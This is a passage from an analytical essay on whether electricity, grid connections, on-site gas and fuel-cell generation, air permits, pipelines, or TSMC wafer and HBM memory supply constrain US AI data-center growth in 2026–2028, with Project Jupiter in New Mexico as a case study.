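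The result depends heavily on that assumption. If deliveries fell 20% short of the October forecast, the industry would need about 75 GW and the gap would shrink to 13 GW. If they fell 34% short, there would be no gap, and chips would limit the industry as much as power did. The estimate therefore shows how much power the industry would lack if chips were not a problem, but it cannot settle whether chips or power is the actual limit.

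The bank's view of the chipmakers is also hard to reconcile with its view of the grid. According to Li, it left its 2027 forecasts for Nvidia and Broadcom essentially unchanged because both companies had already allowed for limits on land, power and buildings in their guidance and had a good idea of where their chips would go. If so, many of the chips in the forecast should have somewhere to run. The bank expects the shortage to fall on other companies, mainly makers of custom chips that do less work per watt, and suppliers of memory and optical parts whose customers can use up stocks before they reorder. That could be true, but a gap of a third seems too large to fall only on the weaker suppliers.

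Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that power will limit every future data center. He has a commercial interest in this claim, since a customer short of power will pay more for chips that do more work per watt, and the bank considers this efficiency Nvidia's strength.

Some of the chips could go abroad. Morgan Stanley has already cut its forecast of the American share of world compute from 60% to 55%. If the 94 GW reflects the new share, the world needs about 171 GW, and each percentage point that moves abroad removes 1.7 GW from the American total. Closing the whole gap this way would require cutting the American share to about 36%. Morgan Stanley doubts that much can move, because European approvals are slow and the Middle East carries political risk. Operators can also replace old chips with new ones in buildings that already have power, a suggestion from BloombergNEF that would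 raise capital spending further (Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*).

The supply side of the sum is harder to judge. In June Morgan Stanley still allowed 15 GW from the existing grid, as it had in November, and counted 19.8 GW of construction at 75% of its nominal size. The analysis by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues implies that 15 GW is generous, because most regions will soon have no spare capacity that meets their own reserve rules. But grid power supplied to American data centers rose 25% in 2025, to about 64.4 GW, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). This implies an increase of about 13 GW. The total includes bitcoin mines, and some of the growth came from sites that Morgan Stanley would have listed as under construction, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Even so, the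 grid can probably supply more than another 15 GW over the next three years if regulators tolerate thinner reserves.

Bitcoin mines help show which shortage matters most. Converting a mine generates no new electricity, and developers want mines for their grid connections and the right to draw power. The bank counts almost 20 GW of large mines with firm connection agreements, and conversions were the largest workaround on its June list. In the same workbook, the bank values getting power three years early at $13.33 per watt, while a mine is worth only about $3.50 per watt as a mine. The $13.33 works out to about $4.4 billion per gigawatt for each year saved. That is near the top of the $1.5–4.5 billion a year that a gigawatt of power seems to be worth, judging by rents and running costs, to an owner who has not yet bought the chips. The $13.33 is the bank's calculation rather than a price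 anyone has paid, but it helps explain why miners are signing leases with AI companies.

There is little direct evidence of idle chips. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them", but Bryant notes that Amazon normally buys servers only a few months before a building opens. A company that orders this late would respond to a power shortage by ordering fewer servers, so unused chips might never pile up. The bank's forecast of delays is also much smaller than its 32 GW gap. In November 2026 it expected about 5 GW of American capacity to open in 2029, a year late, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). The 5 GW is capacity that developers had scheduled, while the 32 GW is measured against chips that may not have a site.

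### The Texas queue

Politicians and power companies often cite the size of the queue for grid connections as proof of need. In October 2025, data centers asking to join the Texas grid totaled 143.5 GW. By June 2026, the queue for all large customers was 438 GW, almost 90% of it data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By August, it had passed 474 GW. As of late 2025, the grid's record demand was about 86 GW.

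Most of the capacity in this queue will not be built. Ninety percent of 474 GW is 427 GW, more than six times the grid power supplied to all American data centers in 2025. At $50 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $21 trillion, or 28 years of capital spending by the 14 largest operators at their 2026 rate. The need for computing in one state also cannot have tripled in ten months, so the queue measures how many developers think a place in it might be worth having.

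Texas has tried to filter out speculative requests. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires new customers of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that they control the site, and offer financial security. They must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead them to drop this one. The rules target problems such as developers without land and multiple requests for the same campus. But the fee is tiny compared with the cost of a large campus, and the queue kept growing after the law passed. In Ohio, where the utility required a financial commitment, the queue fell by more than half.

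In June 2026 Texas regulators approved a new process in which ERCOT, the state's grid operator, studies large customers in groups instead of one at a time, starting with a group called Batch Zero. On August 3, before the process had produced much, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request and paused new connections until the audit was done. Developers who do not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community may lose access to the grid (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*) and aimed to finish by December.

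BloombergNEF warned that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of projects and cost them up to $15 billion, according to Sonal Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026). That is more than three-quarters of the grid power supplied to data centers nationwide in 2025, and all of it is in one state, so the figure too probably includes many projects that would never have opened on time. Morgan Stanley expected a short disruption rather than a collapse in demand. Some developers accepted the governor's conditions within a week. A serious developer may gain if the audit removes rivals from the line, but its project must still wait for a government decision, and more power plants would not shorten that wait.

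Other authorities have focused on who pays. In July 2026, Virginia's regulator told Dominion Energy, which serves Northern Virginia's data centers, to make large customers contribute to the cost of lines and substations built only for them. In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power markets, directed six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones, with replies due in November. Charging developers for their own connections should discourage speculative requests, but it also raises the cost of connecting genuine projects.

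### Cutting use at peak hours

If the grid is short of firm capacity at peak hours, a data center can avoid worsening the shortage by using less grid power then. It could pause some of its work, move it to another site, or run on batteries and backup generators. The utility could then connect it without first securing new plants to cover the few hottest afternoons and coldest mornings of the year. This is the main grid-based reply to the argument that power is the limit, because it uses capacity that already exists.

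The best-known estimate of how much flexible demand the grid could absorb comes from *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University. It uses past demand in 22 regions, covering about 95% of the country's peak load, to calculate how much constant new demand each could take on without exceeding its existing peaks. The total is 76 GW if the new customers cut their yearly use by 0.25%, 98 GW if they cut it by 0.5%, and 126 GW if they cut it by 1%. Even the lowest figure is more than twice Morgan Stanley's 32 GW gap.

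The price looks small compared with the cost of delay. At a rent of $10–13 billion a year, giving up 0.25% of the output of a 1 GW site costs $25–33 million, while a month's delay costs $0.8–1.1 billion. AI companies also seem to need less reliability than older data center customers did. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta designs many of its own AI data centers to be available only 99% of the time, with no backup generators. Such a site can in principle tolerate power cuts 1% of the time, although its owner may already expect equipment failures to use up that allowance.

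The Duke estimate, however, covers whole regions and does not account for whether the lines near a particular site can carry the load, so a campus like Oracle's in Wisconsin would still have to wait for its transmission line. Future peaks may also differ from those in the historical data. And a data center gains nothing from being flexible if the utility's study still assumes that it will draw full power at the worst moment. Texas already lets power plants connect before network upgrades are finished if they agree to cut their output when lines are full, and Works in Progress credits this for much of the state's speed in connecting them. Senate Bill 6 similarly requires large customers that connect after 2025 to be able to cut their use in a grid emergency, but this requirement does not by itself get a data center connected earlier.

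Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect flexible load to play a smaller part than on-site generation, because a flexible data center still depends on a utility that may move the date for grid power by two years, often without paying a penalty. AI companies will pay a great deal to avoid that risk.

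## Whether on-site generation removes the power limit

A developer that cannot get grid power in time can build its own power plant. If spending more can always bring a plant online by the time the chips arrive, power only adds to the cost of a data center; otherwise it limits how much capacity developers can deliver.

Epoch AI argued in December 2025, in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power adds to the cost of data centers but does not limit how much capacity can be built. Dylan Patel made a similar case in the March 2026 interview. The argument has three premises: power is a small part of what a data center costs, many technologies can supply it, and builders will pay extra to get it quickly.

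The premise about cost is well supported. In Epoch AI's model, electricity makes up 7% of yearly costs. If that share also applies to an H100, doubling the price of power would add roughly 10 cents an hour to the cost of the chip. Labs short of compute have paid as much as $1.00 an hour more than the chip costs to deploy.

A private power plant is also cheap next to the data center it serves. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that the plant typically costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT load, a tenth of the roughly $50 billion for the data center. They write for Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, so their estimate does not independently support his view.

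Their figure is higher than Patel's $1.5–3.5 billion per gigawatt of generating capacity because a gigawatt of computers needs more than a gigawatt of generators, to cover cooling, electrical losses and reserve. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each for 1.4 GW of IT load, or about 1.5 times as much generating capacity as IT load. At the top of Patel's range, that ratio gives $5.3 billion per gigawatt of IT load.

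### What an earlier start is worth

The value of starting a year earlier depends on what the owner has already bought. If the start is delayed by a year, an owner with chips in storage loses nearly all of the $10–13 billion yearly rent. An owner who has bought nothing also forgoes the rent but postpones $8.5 billion in yearly costs.

Many owners order servers late, so they have a finished building but no chips. Such an owner can put off $6 billion a year in computing hardware costs and $0.6 billion a year in electricity costs. The hardware cost is Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion spread over five years.

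| Already bought when power is late | Value of one year saved | Value of two years saved | Time saved that would repay a $5 billion plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.5–4.5 billion | $3–9 billion | 13–40 months |
| Building only | $3.4–6.4 billion | $7–13 billion | 9–18 months |
| Building and chips | $9.4–12.4 billion | $19–25 billion | 5–6 months |

For an owner who has not yet bought anything, a plant that saves one year does not pay for itself, and one that saves two years might. The plant pays for itself even at the low end of the range when the wait for grid power is four years, the American average. These calculations leave out interest, assume that gas costs about as much as grid electricity, and treat the plant as worthless once the grid connection arrives. In practice, the owner can keep the plant as backup or sell the machines. But an owner who waits can also buy newer chips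 that do more computing per dollar, so the delay costs less than the table suggests.

The calculation looks much better for an AI lab. Holbrook and colleagues say that a gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year when a lab sells access to its models, enough to cover the price of the power plant in about 20 days. This compares revenue from the whole data center with the cost of the power plant alone, and a developer that rents out the site receives far less. Still, the high revenue explains why labs accept expensive power. Holbrook and colleagues also argue that buyers will accept 30% lower efficiency to start sooner. Such a plant burns about 43% more fuel for the same output, which would add at most $0.26 billion a year per gigawatt, even if fuel made up the whole electricity bill.

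### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar

Most on-site plants burn natural gas in turbines or reciprocating (piston) engines. Fuel cells also run on gas, but they produce electricity without burning it. The most efficient option is a combined-cycle plant, which uses the waste heat from a large gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. It turns about 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, compared with about 40% for a gas turbine alone. Engines and fuel cells mostly fall in between.

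| Technology | Delivery | Reliability away from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbines, about 400 MW each | New orders arrive after 2030 | One failure removes a large block of power |
| Aeroderivative turbines (adapted jet engines), 30–115 MW | Also scarce; a resold order can arrive within a couple of years | Can change output within 5–8 minutes, but fast swings in load strain the machine |
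| Reciprocating engines, 0.5–20 MW | Sooner, as manufacturers are expanding quickly | One failure matters little, but there are many machines to maintain |
| Fuel cells, in banks of small modules | Sooner, with lighter permitting | Need extra equipment for sudden changes in load; unproven at gigawatt scale |
| Solar with batteries | No pipeline or air permit for combustion, but a lot of land | Depends on weather and storage |

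Developers of on-site plants compete with utilities for turbines, so AI companies have shifted toward reciprocating engines, which utilities buy in small numbers. Twenty-two manufacturers have won off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. INNIO, which makes the engines for Shackelford County, plans to raise its total production capacity from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030.

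Solar has a much shorter record. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that the data center was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate a site would be down for 70 hours a year, compared with about six hours for the average American grid connection, which SemiAnalysis estimates is available 99.93% of the time. Some AI work can tolerate that much downtime, but a gigawatt site would need far more land and storage than the one in Sparks.

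Developers can choose among many technologies to generate power on site, but they have less choice of fuel. Turbines, engines and fuel cells nearly all run on natural gas, so a developer that switches from one to another may still have to wait for the same pipeline.

### Orders and running plants

By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter. Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW in 2026, and Google, long reluctant to generate its own power from gas, ordered 930 MW of off-grid turbines for a campus in Armstrong County, Texas. Orders of this size support the premise that builders will pay for speed.

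Far less on-site generation is running. The same analysts expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of US IT load by the end of 2026, although elsewhere in the article they say the 3 GW is already running. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected 21 GW of new US data centers in 2026, so even if all 3 GW had started that year, it would be about a seventh of the total.

The gap between 75 GW and 3 GW is not a failure rate, because the 75 GW measures generator capacity, including spare machines, and the 3 GW measures IT load. At Shackelford County's ratio, 75 GW of generators would serve about 50 GW of IT load. More than a quarter of the orders were also less than six months old, and plants ordered that spring could not reasonably have been expected to be running by September.

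The orders also don't show that the plants will open on time. Some buyers have put down deposits on turbines without a site for them, hoping to resell their places in the manufacturers' queues, so a binding order can exist without a data center to use the turbines. One buyer paid 16% above the original price for such a place, or 46% with all costs included, which is good evidence that turbines are scarce.

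The plants that open in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test. SemiAnalysis forecasts several years of growth above 100%, and doubling each year would bring the 3 GW to 12 GW by the end of 2028. Morgan Stanley's base case includes 25 GW of on-site gas and fuel cells by then and still leaves a shortage of 32 GW. The 25 GW figure probably measures generation rather than IT load, but reaching it would still take much faster growth than doubling each year. The 6 GW of fuel cells in the bank's estimate is also more than the roughly 3.8 GW that customers had ordered by September.

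### Contracts and air permits

An on-site project needs financing before it can order equipment. Traditionally, a developer could apply for a grid connection and secure a site with a few million dollars, but an off-grid gigawatt takes billions up front. Lenders want a long-term contract with a creditworthy customer, customers want a credible delivery date, and the developer cannot offer a date until it has paid deposits on the equipment. On-site power therefore eases the power shortage partly by using about 10% more capital per gigawatt.

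xAI avoided this problem by building its own plant. Other projects use a data center developer that also builds the power plant, or a separate power company such as VoltaGrid that sells electricity under a long contract. Separate contracts bring a new risk for the customer, which may have to pay for a finished building while the power plant is late, or for a finished power plant with no building to serve.

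The developer also needs an air permit. Regulators begin with the plant's potential to emit, which is the amount of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full output all year. For most on-site turbines and engines, a potential of 250 tons or more of any one pollutant brings a major-source review, with air-quality modeling, public comment and potentially years of delay. Nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, often decide the matter. For a 250 MW plant with good pollution controls, the sum is:

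250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 grams per kWh = 219 metric tons, or 241 US tons

A plant of 259 MW would therefore reach the limit, and a one-gigawatt plant would emit almost four times the limit. In Dallas and Houston, which fail the federal standard for ozone, the limit for NOx is 25 tons, so a 26 MW plant with the same emission rate would reach it.

A developer can stay below the threshold by accepting an enforceable cap on its hours or fuel. It can also build the power plant in a state where permitting is easier. xAI's Colossus 2 has its computers in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and its power plant on the Mississippi side. Mississippi classed turbines there as temporary, which let the company run them for up to a year without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. In March 2026, the state approved a permanent 1.2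 GW plant with 41 turbines.

Permitting in Texas can be faster still. One developer there paid a $900 fee and received authorization for 560 MW of fuel cells in 26 days. Holbrook and colleagues do not treat such a permit as a sign that construction will follow, because the holder may have no tenant, equipment or gas.

### Gas, machines and workers

The United States produces plenty of gas, but a plant needs a pipeline with enough spare capacity and a contract that guarantees delivery. Laura Swett, chair of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), blamed infrastructure bottlenecks for the limits on supply when the agency proposed easier rules for pipelines (Howland, 2026, *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects*). Inside Texas, a pipeline developer deals mainly with one state agency, although a landowner who refuses to sell access can force a private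 line to take another route. A line that crosses state borders or federal land may need several approvals.

Gas contracts also help show which on-site power plans are serious. The Nexus Hubbard campus has a contract for 150 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 750 MW of engines. Its pending air permit covers 5,230 MW, which would take about seven times as much gas. The developer may plan to buy more later, but for now the contract is better evidence than the permit of how much power the campus will have.

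On-site generators need transformers, switchgear and controls to combine their output, and data centers need much of the same equipment for their own buildings. An on-site plant can therefore avoid the queue for a grid connection but lengthen the queue for this equipment. Holbrook and colleagues think the bottleneck is shifting from the generators to the supporting equipment.

Labor can also limit on-site generation. Large combined-cycle plants need only about one construction worker for every two megawatts at the peak, but they depend on boilermakers, and the whole country has only about 10,200 of them. Engines don't need boilermakers, but they do need electricians, so the power plant competes for workers with the data center next door. Fuel cells avoid the scarcest trades, which is one reason customers will pay for them.

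### Running without the grid

A large grid absorbs sudden changes in demand because thousands of heavy generators are spinning at once. An off-grid data center has to provide this stability itself, and AI training makes this difficult because thousands of chips start and stop work together. At Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site, demand jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second. Such swings can twist and wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth the swings.

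Swings in load can also cause a permit problem. Modern turbines keep emissions low only above roughly half their rated output, or about 35% with upgrades, so a sudden drop in computing can raise their emissions.

Off-grid sites also need power sources that supply enough current during a short circuit for safety equipment to detect it. Turbines and engines can briefly supply five to ten times their normal current, which trips a breaker. The electronics that connect fuel cells, solar panels and batteries allow only about 1.2 to 2 times the normal current, so a conventional breaker may not respond. Engineers can add spinning machines called synchronous condensers to supply more current, at further cost.

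Engineers can solve all of these problems, but they have little experience at this scale. Fuel cells use supercapacitors, devices that release stored energy quickly, to cover sudden jumps in demand. SemiAnalysis estimates that a 2.45 GW fuel-cell plant would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation it cites has 58 MW.

Many developers plan to reduce these risks by connecting to the grid later, using the on-site plant for power until then and as backup afterward. The wait is expected to last a few years. A data center can also connect directly to an existing power plant, as in Freestone County, Texas, where regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center. That can speed up one project but adds no generation to the region. In the two arrangements Texas had approved by May 2026, the power plant must return its full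 output to the grid within 30 minutes if the grid operator asks.

### Project Jupiter

The fuel-cell plant that would need those supercapacitors is for Project Jupiter, a data-center campus near Santa Teresa in southern New Mexico. Oracle is the tenant, and OpenAI is to use the campus's 1.3 GW of computing capacity. The four planned buildings and their contents could cost up to $165 billion, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). The campus was meant to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating all its own power.

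In November 2025, the developer applied for permits for two separate gas plants, East and West. West alone had 54 turbines with a combined output of about 1.7 GW. The East plant could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year, so the developer asked for a cap of 248.9 tons, just below the threshold for a major-source review. State officials objected that they could not practically enforce a limit so close to the threshold, and the developer lowered the cap on each plant to 245 tons.

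The state then announced that it intended to issue the permits. More than 7,000 public comments followed, and in March 2026 officials agreed to hold a hearing and put off the decision by several months (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*). On April 27, the developer withdrew both applications and said it would use Bloom Energy fuel cells instead. It expected the new design to emit about 37 tons of NOx a year, 92% less than the earlier one.

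After the change of machines, the campus still needed gas from the planned Green Chile pipeline, which the pipeline company Energy Transfer was due to have in service by August 15. In July, New Mexico's land commissioner refused for a second time to let the line cross state land, citing minimal revenue and environmental concerns, according to *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (D'Ammassa, 2026). August 15 passed without an approved route, and Energy Transfer moved the in-service date to February 1, 2027.

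Construction Owners reported that the federal land agency sped up its review of the pipeline route, although environmental groups argued that the change to fuel cells made the need for the pipeline uncertain. FERC also moved unusually quickly, but meeting the new date required a faster approval than any comparable project on record had received. In September, SemiAnalysis expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and full supply in mid-2028. New Mexico's attorney general called FERC's review "inadequate" in October (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review of proposed Project Jupiter gas*).

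Meanwhile, the new air permit ran into trouble. Bowling (2026), in *Hearing for Project Jupiter data center's air quality permit application rescheduled*, reported that the developer's lawyer asked for an early hearing and warned that her client would lose $325 million a month from November. She had an incentive to stress the cost of delay, but the figure is plausible for a company that owns the buildings but not the chips. It works out to $250 million a month per gigawatt of IT load, well below the $0.8–1.1 billion that the computers would rent for.

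The hearing moved forward to September 14, but in August the state's Supreme Court paused the proceedings. A clean-energy group had argued that a hearing was premature while the pipeline lacked approval, according to States Newsroom. On September 17, the court unanimously lifted the pause and rejected the challenge (Salas, 2026, in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

A week later, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice over the energy delays. Force majeure is a contract term for events outside a party's control that can excuse it from meeting an obligation on time. Such a notice does not by itself cancel a project, and in October Oracle was considering bringing in gas by truck until the pipeline was ready, as Gentin (2026) reported in *Oracle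 to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*.

Nexithon Technologies reports that trucked gas costs about four times as much as pipeline gas and that Oracle already uses it at a site near Salt Lake City. Even if pipeline gas accounted for the whole $0.6 billion yearly electricity bill for a gigawatt, trucking would add about $1.8 billion a year. For Jupiter's 1.3 GW, that is about $195 million a month, which could make sense because it is less than the developer's claimed loss. Volume is the harder problem. At the ratio in the Hubbard contract, Jupiter would need more than 300 million cubic feet a day at full load, or hundreds of truckloads, so trucks could probably supply only a first phase.

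Trucks also would not remove the need for an air permit. In October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that state staff had noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling of the fuel-cell plant. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality permit* (Gentin, 2026) reported that by November 5 the state and the developers were jointly asking to delay the hearing, the first time the developers had wanted more time. The finished buildings still had no power, and the state's deadline for a decision was November 23. In July, the developers' lawyers had worried that even an October hearing would leave officials too little time to meet that deadline.

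### Where the limit moves

Jupiter shows that money can't always solve a power shortage. Oracle and OpenAI had the money, the developer changed technology when the first one ran into opposition, and everyone involved had a strong reason to hurry, but they still had neither a permit nor a pipeline. Faster work by the local utility would not have solved the problem at this site, and even a finished pipeline would add no running compute without an air permit.

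But Jupiter may be an unusually bad case, since it faced opposition to its air permit and also needed a pipeline across contested public land. A developer in Texas could have avoided some of these obstacles, and OpenAI's off-grid campus there is similar in size and was about to start operating in September. A difficult permit is mostly a reason for a company that has not yet picked a site to go elsewhere, but it can be a hard limit once the buildings are up, as in New Mexico, because moving is no longer realistic.

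Epoch AI and Patel are therefore probably right about power over several years, because the premium is affordable, manufacturers are expanding, and developers can learn which states will let them build. Their argument is much weaker for capacity due in 2027, because paying more cannot reliably shorten a public hearing or a pipeline review. On-site generation removes the wait for a utility, but many projects must then wait for permits, pipelines and electrical equipment instead. How much compute this delays also depends on whether there are enough chips for the sites that do get power.

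## The case that chips and memory are the limit

In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argued in March that accelerators had become scarcer than powered sites, and that hyperscalers would have spent even more if the chip industry could have supplied them. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells the supply models that their argument relies on. They use "silicon" to mean several products, made in different factories, all of which an accelerator needs.

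### From wafers to accelerators

An accelerator starts as a 12-inch silicon wafer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company with roughly 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips, prints circuits on the wafer and cuts it into dozens of logic dies, the pieces that do the computing. Most new designs in 2026 use N3, TSMC's family of 3-nanometer processes. On separate wafers, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes DRAM, the working memory of computers. The memory maker stacks eight or twelve DRAM dies to form high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor much faster than ordinary DRAM. TSMC then mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a layer that wires them together. It calls this form of advanced packaging CoWoS.

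Packaging can't begin until the HBM has arrived. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes that a finished logic wafer takes about ten weeks to become a sold accelerator, the last eight of them from the start of packaging. Output follows the same minimum rule as a data center:

accelerators = min(sets of logic dies, sets of HBM, packaging slots)

Packaging was the smallest of the three in 2023, when TSMC could process 13,000–16,000 CoWoS wafers a month. By the end of 2025 it could process 65,000–75,000, and analysts expected 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. Other companies, including Amkor, ASE and Intel, can also package chips. Chiam and colleagues considered packaging tight but easing, and pointed out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for logic wafers it cannot make.

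### Why supply responds slowly

Chip factories, or fabs, make chips in cleanrooms, where the ventilation replaces all the air about every three seconds. Even a manufacturer with plenty of money and machines on order can't add capacity until it has a cleanroom to put the machines in. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new fab takes two to three years to build.

The 2026 shortage therefore stems from decisions made several years earlier. TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as hyperscalers began to spend far more on AI, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. It rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025. In January 2026 the company planned to spend $52–56 billion that year, and by October it had raised the plan to $60–64 billion. Wei said in January that the new spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and that he was looking to 2028 and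 2029 for a real increase.

This caution was reasonable for TSMC, because nearly all of a contract chipmaker's costs are in its fabs, and an idle fab costs almost as much as a busy one. But Stratechery argues that TSMC's caution moves the risk to its customers, who lose revenue when they cannot get enough chips.

Memory makers had even more reason to be careful after losing money in 2023, and they stopped building new fabs. Patel expects few significant new memory fabs before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, memory makers have to produce more in their current buildings or buy old ones, as Micron did in Taiwan.

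Patel concludes that chips have the longest lead times in the supply chain. Fabs take longer to build than data center buildings, but the average wait for grid power in the United States is longer still, so his conclusion holds only if developers can generate their own power.

### The shortage of N3 wafers

Nvidia's Rubin generation, Google's seventh-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium3 all moved to N3 at about the same time. These are the companies' main accelerators, and many of the processors and networking chips around them also use N3. Before these moves, most N3 chips had gone into smartphones and PCs.

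In the model used by Chiam and colleagues, AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some production steps to other fabs.

The 86% is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks, because phone makers had already planned to move their best chips to N2, the next process, which explains part of the fall in phones' share. Better evidence is that TSMC turned customers away. Patel says that Google asked for much more TPU capacity in late 2025 and was told it could get perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Nvidia had placed firm orders earlier. TSMC had no unused N3 capacity to offer either company, so Google's shortage was not only a result of Nvidia outbidding it.

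Wafer prices are a weaker indicator of shortage. In June, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that the company would keep its prices stable, although it would take a long time to meet demand (Morales 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*). TSMC rations what it sells, so a severe shortage could leave its prices almost unchanged.

Smartphones are the most obvious source of extra wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculated what would happen if TSMC moved some of the 437,000 N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to AI companies. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, which can be used to convert those results into gigawatts.

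| Smartphone wafers moved to AI | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPUs | Equivalent in Rubin capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 22,000) | About 0.1 million | About 0.3 million | 0.4 GW |
| 25% (about 109,000) | About 0.7 million | About 1.5 million | 2 GW |

Patel expected the United States to add about 20 GW in 2026, so even the larger transfer would add only a tenth of that. It would also require phone orders to collapse. TSMC's smartphone revenue instead rose 10% in the third quarter of 2026, although some of that came from N2.

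### What TSMC's customers told Wei

On TSMC's earnings call in January 2026, Wei said he had asked cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity. They replied that they had started working on power five or six years earlier, that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", and that he should fix that first. Wei added that TSMC had looked into turbines, racks and cooling systems and had found no problem so far.

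If the account is accurate, it is strong evidence, because the cloud companies know how many powered sites they have. But Wei was describing private conversations, and both sides had a reason to say that silicon was the limit. TSMC's shareholders like to hear that customers want more silicon. The customers wanted TSMC to build more fabs at its own risk, so they had good reason to tell Wei that power was not the problem. However, TSMC also had a reason not to call itself the bottleneck, since doing so encourages customers to try Samsung or Intel.

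Wei was less one-sided later, in June, when he named power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers as bottlenecks (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*). At the same event, he said, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

### Why HBM uses so much DRAM capacity

A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Each die needs room for vertical wires through the stack and for a much wider connection to the processor, so fewer bits fit on a wafer. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one faulty layer can ruin the whole stack. Chiam and colleagues expect HBM4, which Nvidia's Rubin uses, to need nearly four times as much area as ordinary DRAM. Nvidia wants HBM4 to run at speeds that memory makers struggle to reach without discarding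 many chips.

Accelerator designers accept this cost because of the speed. One HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second:

2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 = about 2.5 terabytes per second

Patel estimates that ordinary DRAM connected along the same 13 millimeters of the chip's edge would deliver about 0.06–0.13 terabytes per second. An accelerator with ordinary DRAM could have several times as much memory from the same wafers, but its processors would spend most of their time waiting for data. Patel doubts that customers would want the slower service, even at a much lower price.

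Phones and PCs use a lot of DRAM, so a fall in consumer sales could free some for AI. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% cut in consumer devices would release 27,690 million gigabits of DRAM, equal to nearly 80% of the HBM that customers want in 2026. That percentage compares bits of ordinary DRAM with bits of HBM, which takes more wafer area per bit. If HBM takes three times as much, a memory maker that used the freed wafers for HBM would get only a third as many bits. If it takes four times as much, the maker would get a quarter.

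| Cut in consumer devices | DRAM released (million gigabits) | Share of HBM demand, bit for bit | At three to one | At four to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,076 | 32% | 11% | 8% |
| 25% | 27,690 | 80% | 27% | 20% |
| 50% | 55,390 | 160% | 53% | 40% |

A 25% cut would therefore meet only about 27% of HBM demand, and less for HBM4. Chiam and colleagues expected a cut of 10–15%. They also thought memory makers had already planned for it. If so, much of this memory was not spare.

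But AI servers also need ordinary DRAM, which requires no conversion. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM, and every two GPUs share a processor with 1,536 GB of ordinary DRAM. If each gigabyte of HBM takes up as much DRAM capacity as three to four gigabytes of ordinary memory, each GPU, with its half of the processor's memory, takes up as much as 1,630–1,920 GB. A 10% cut in consumer devices would then free enough memory for about 0.7–0.8 million GPUs. TSMC would have to take about a quarter of the smartphone wafers to make logic dies for that many. A mild consumer slump could therefore free enough memory for a substantial number of GPUs, but it would take a severe one to free enough wafers for their logic dies.

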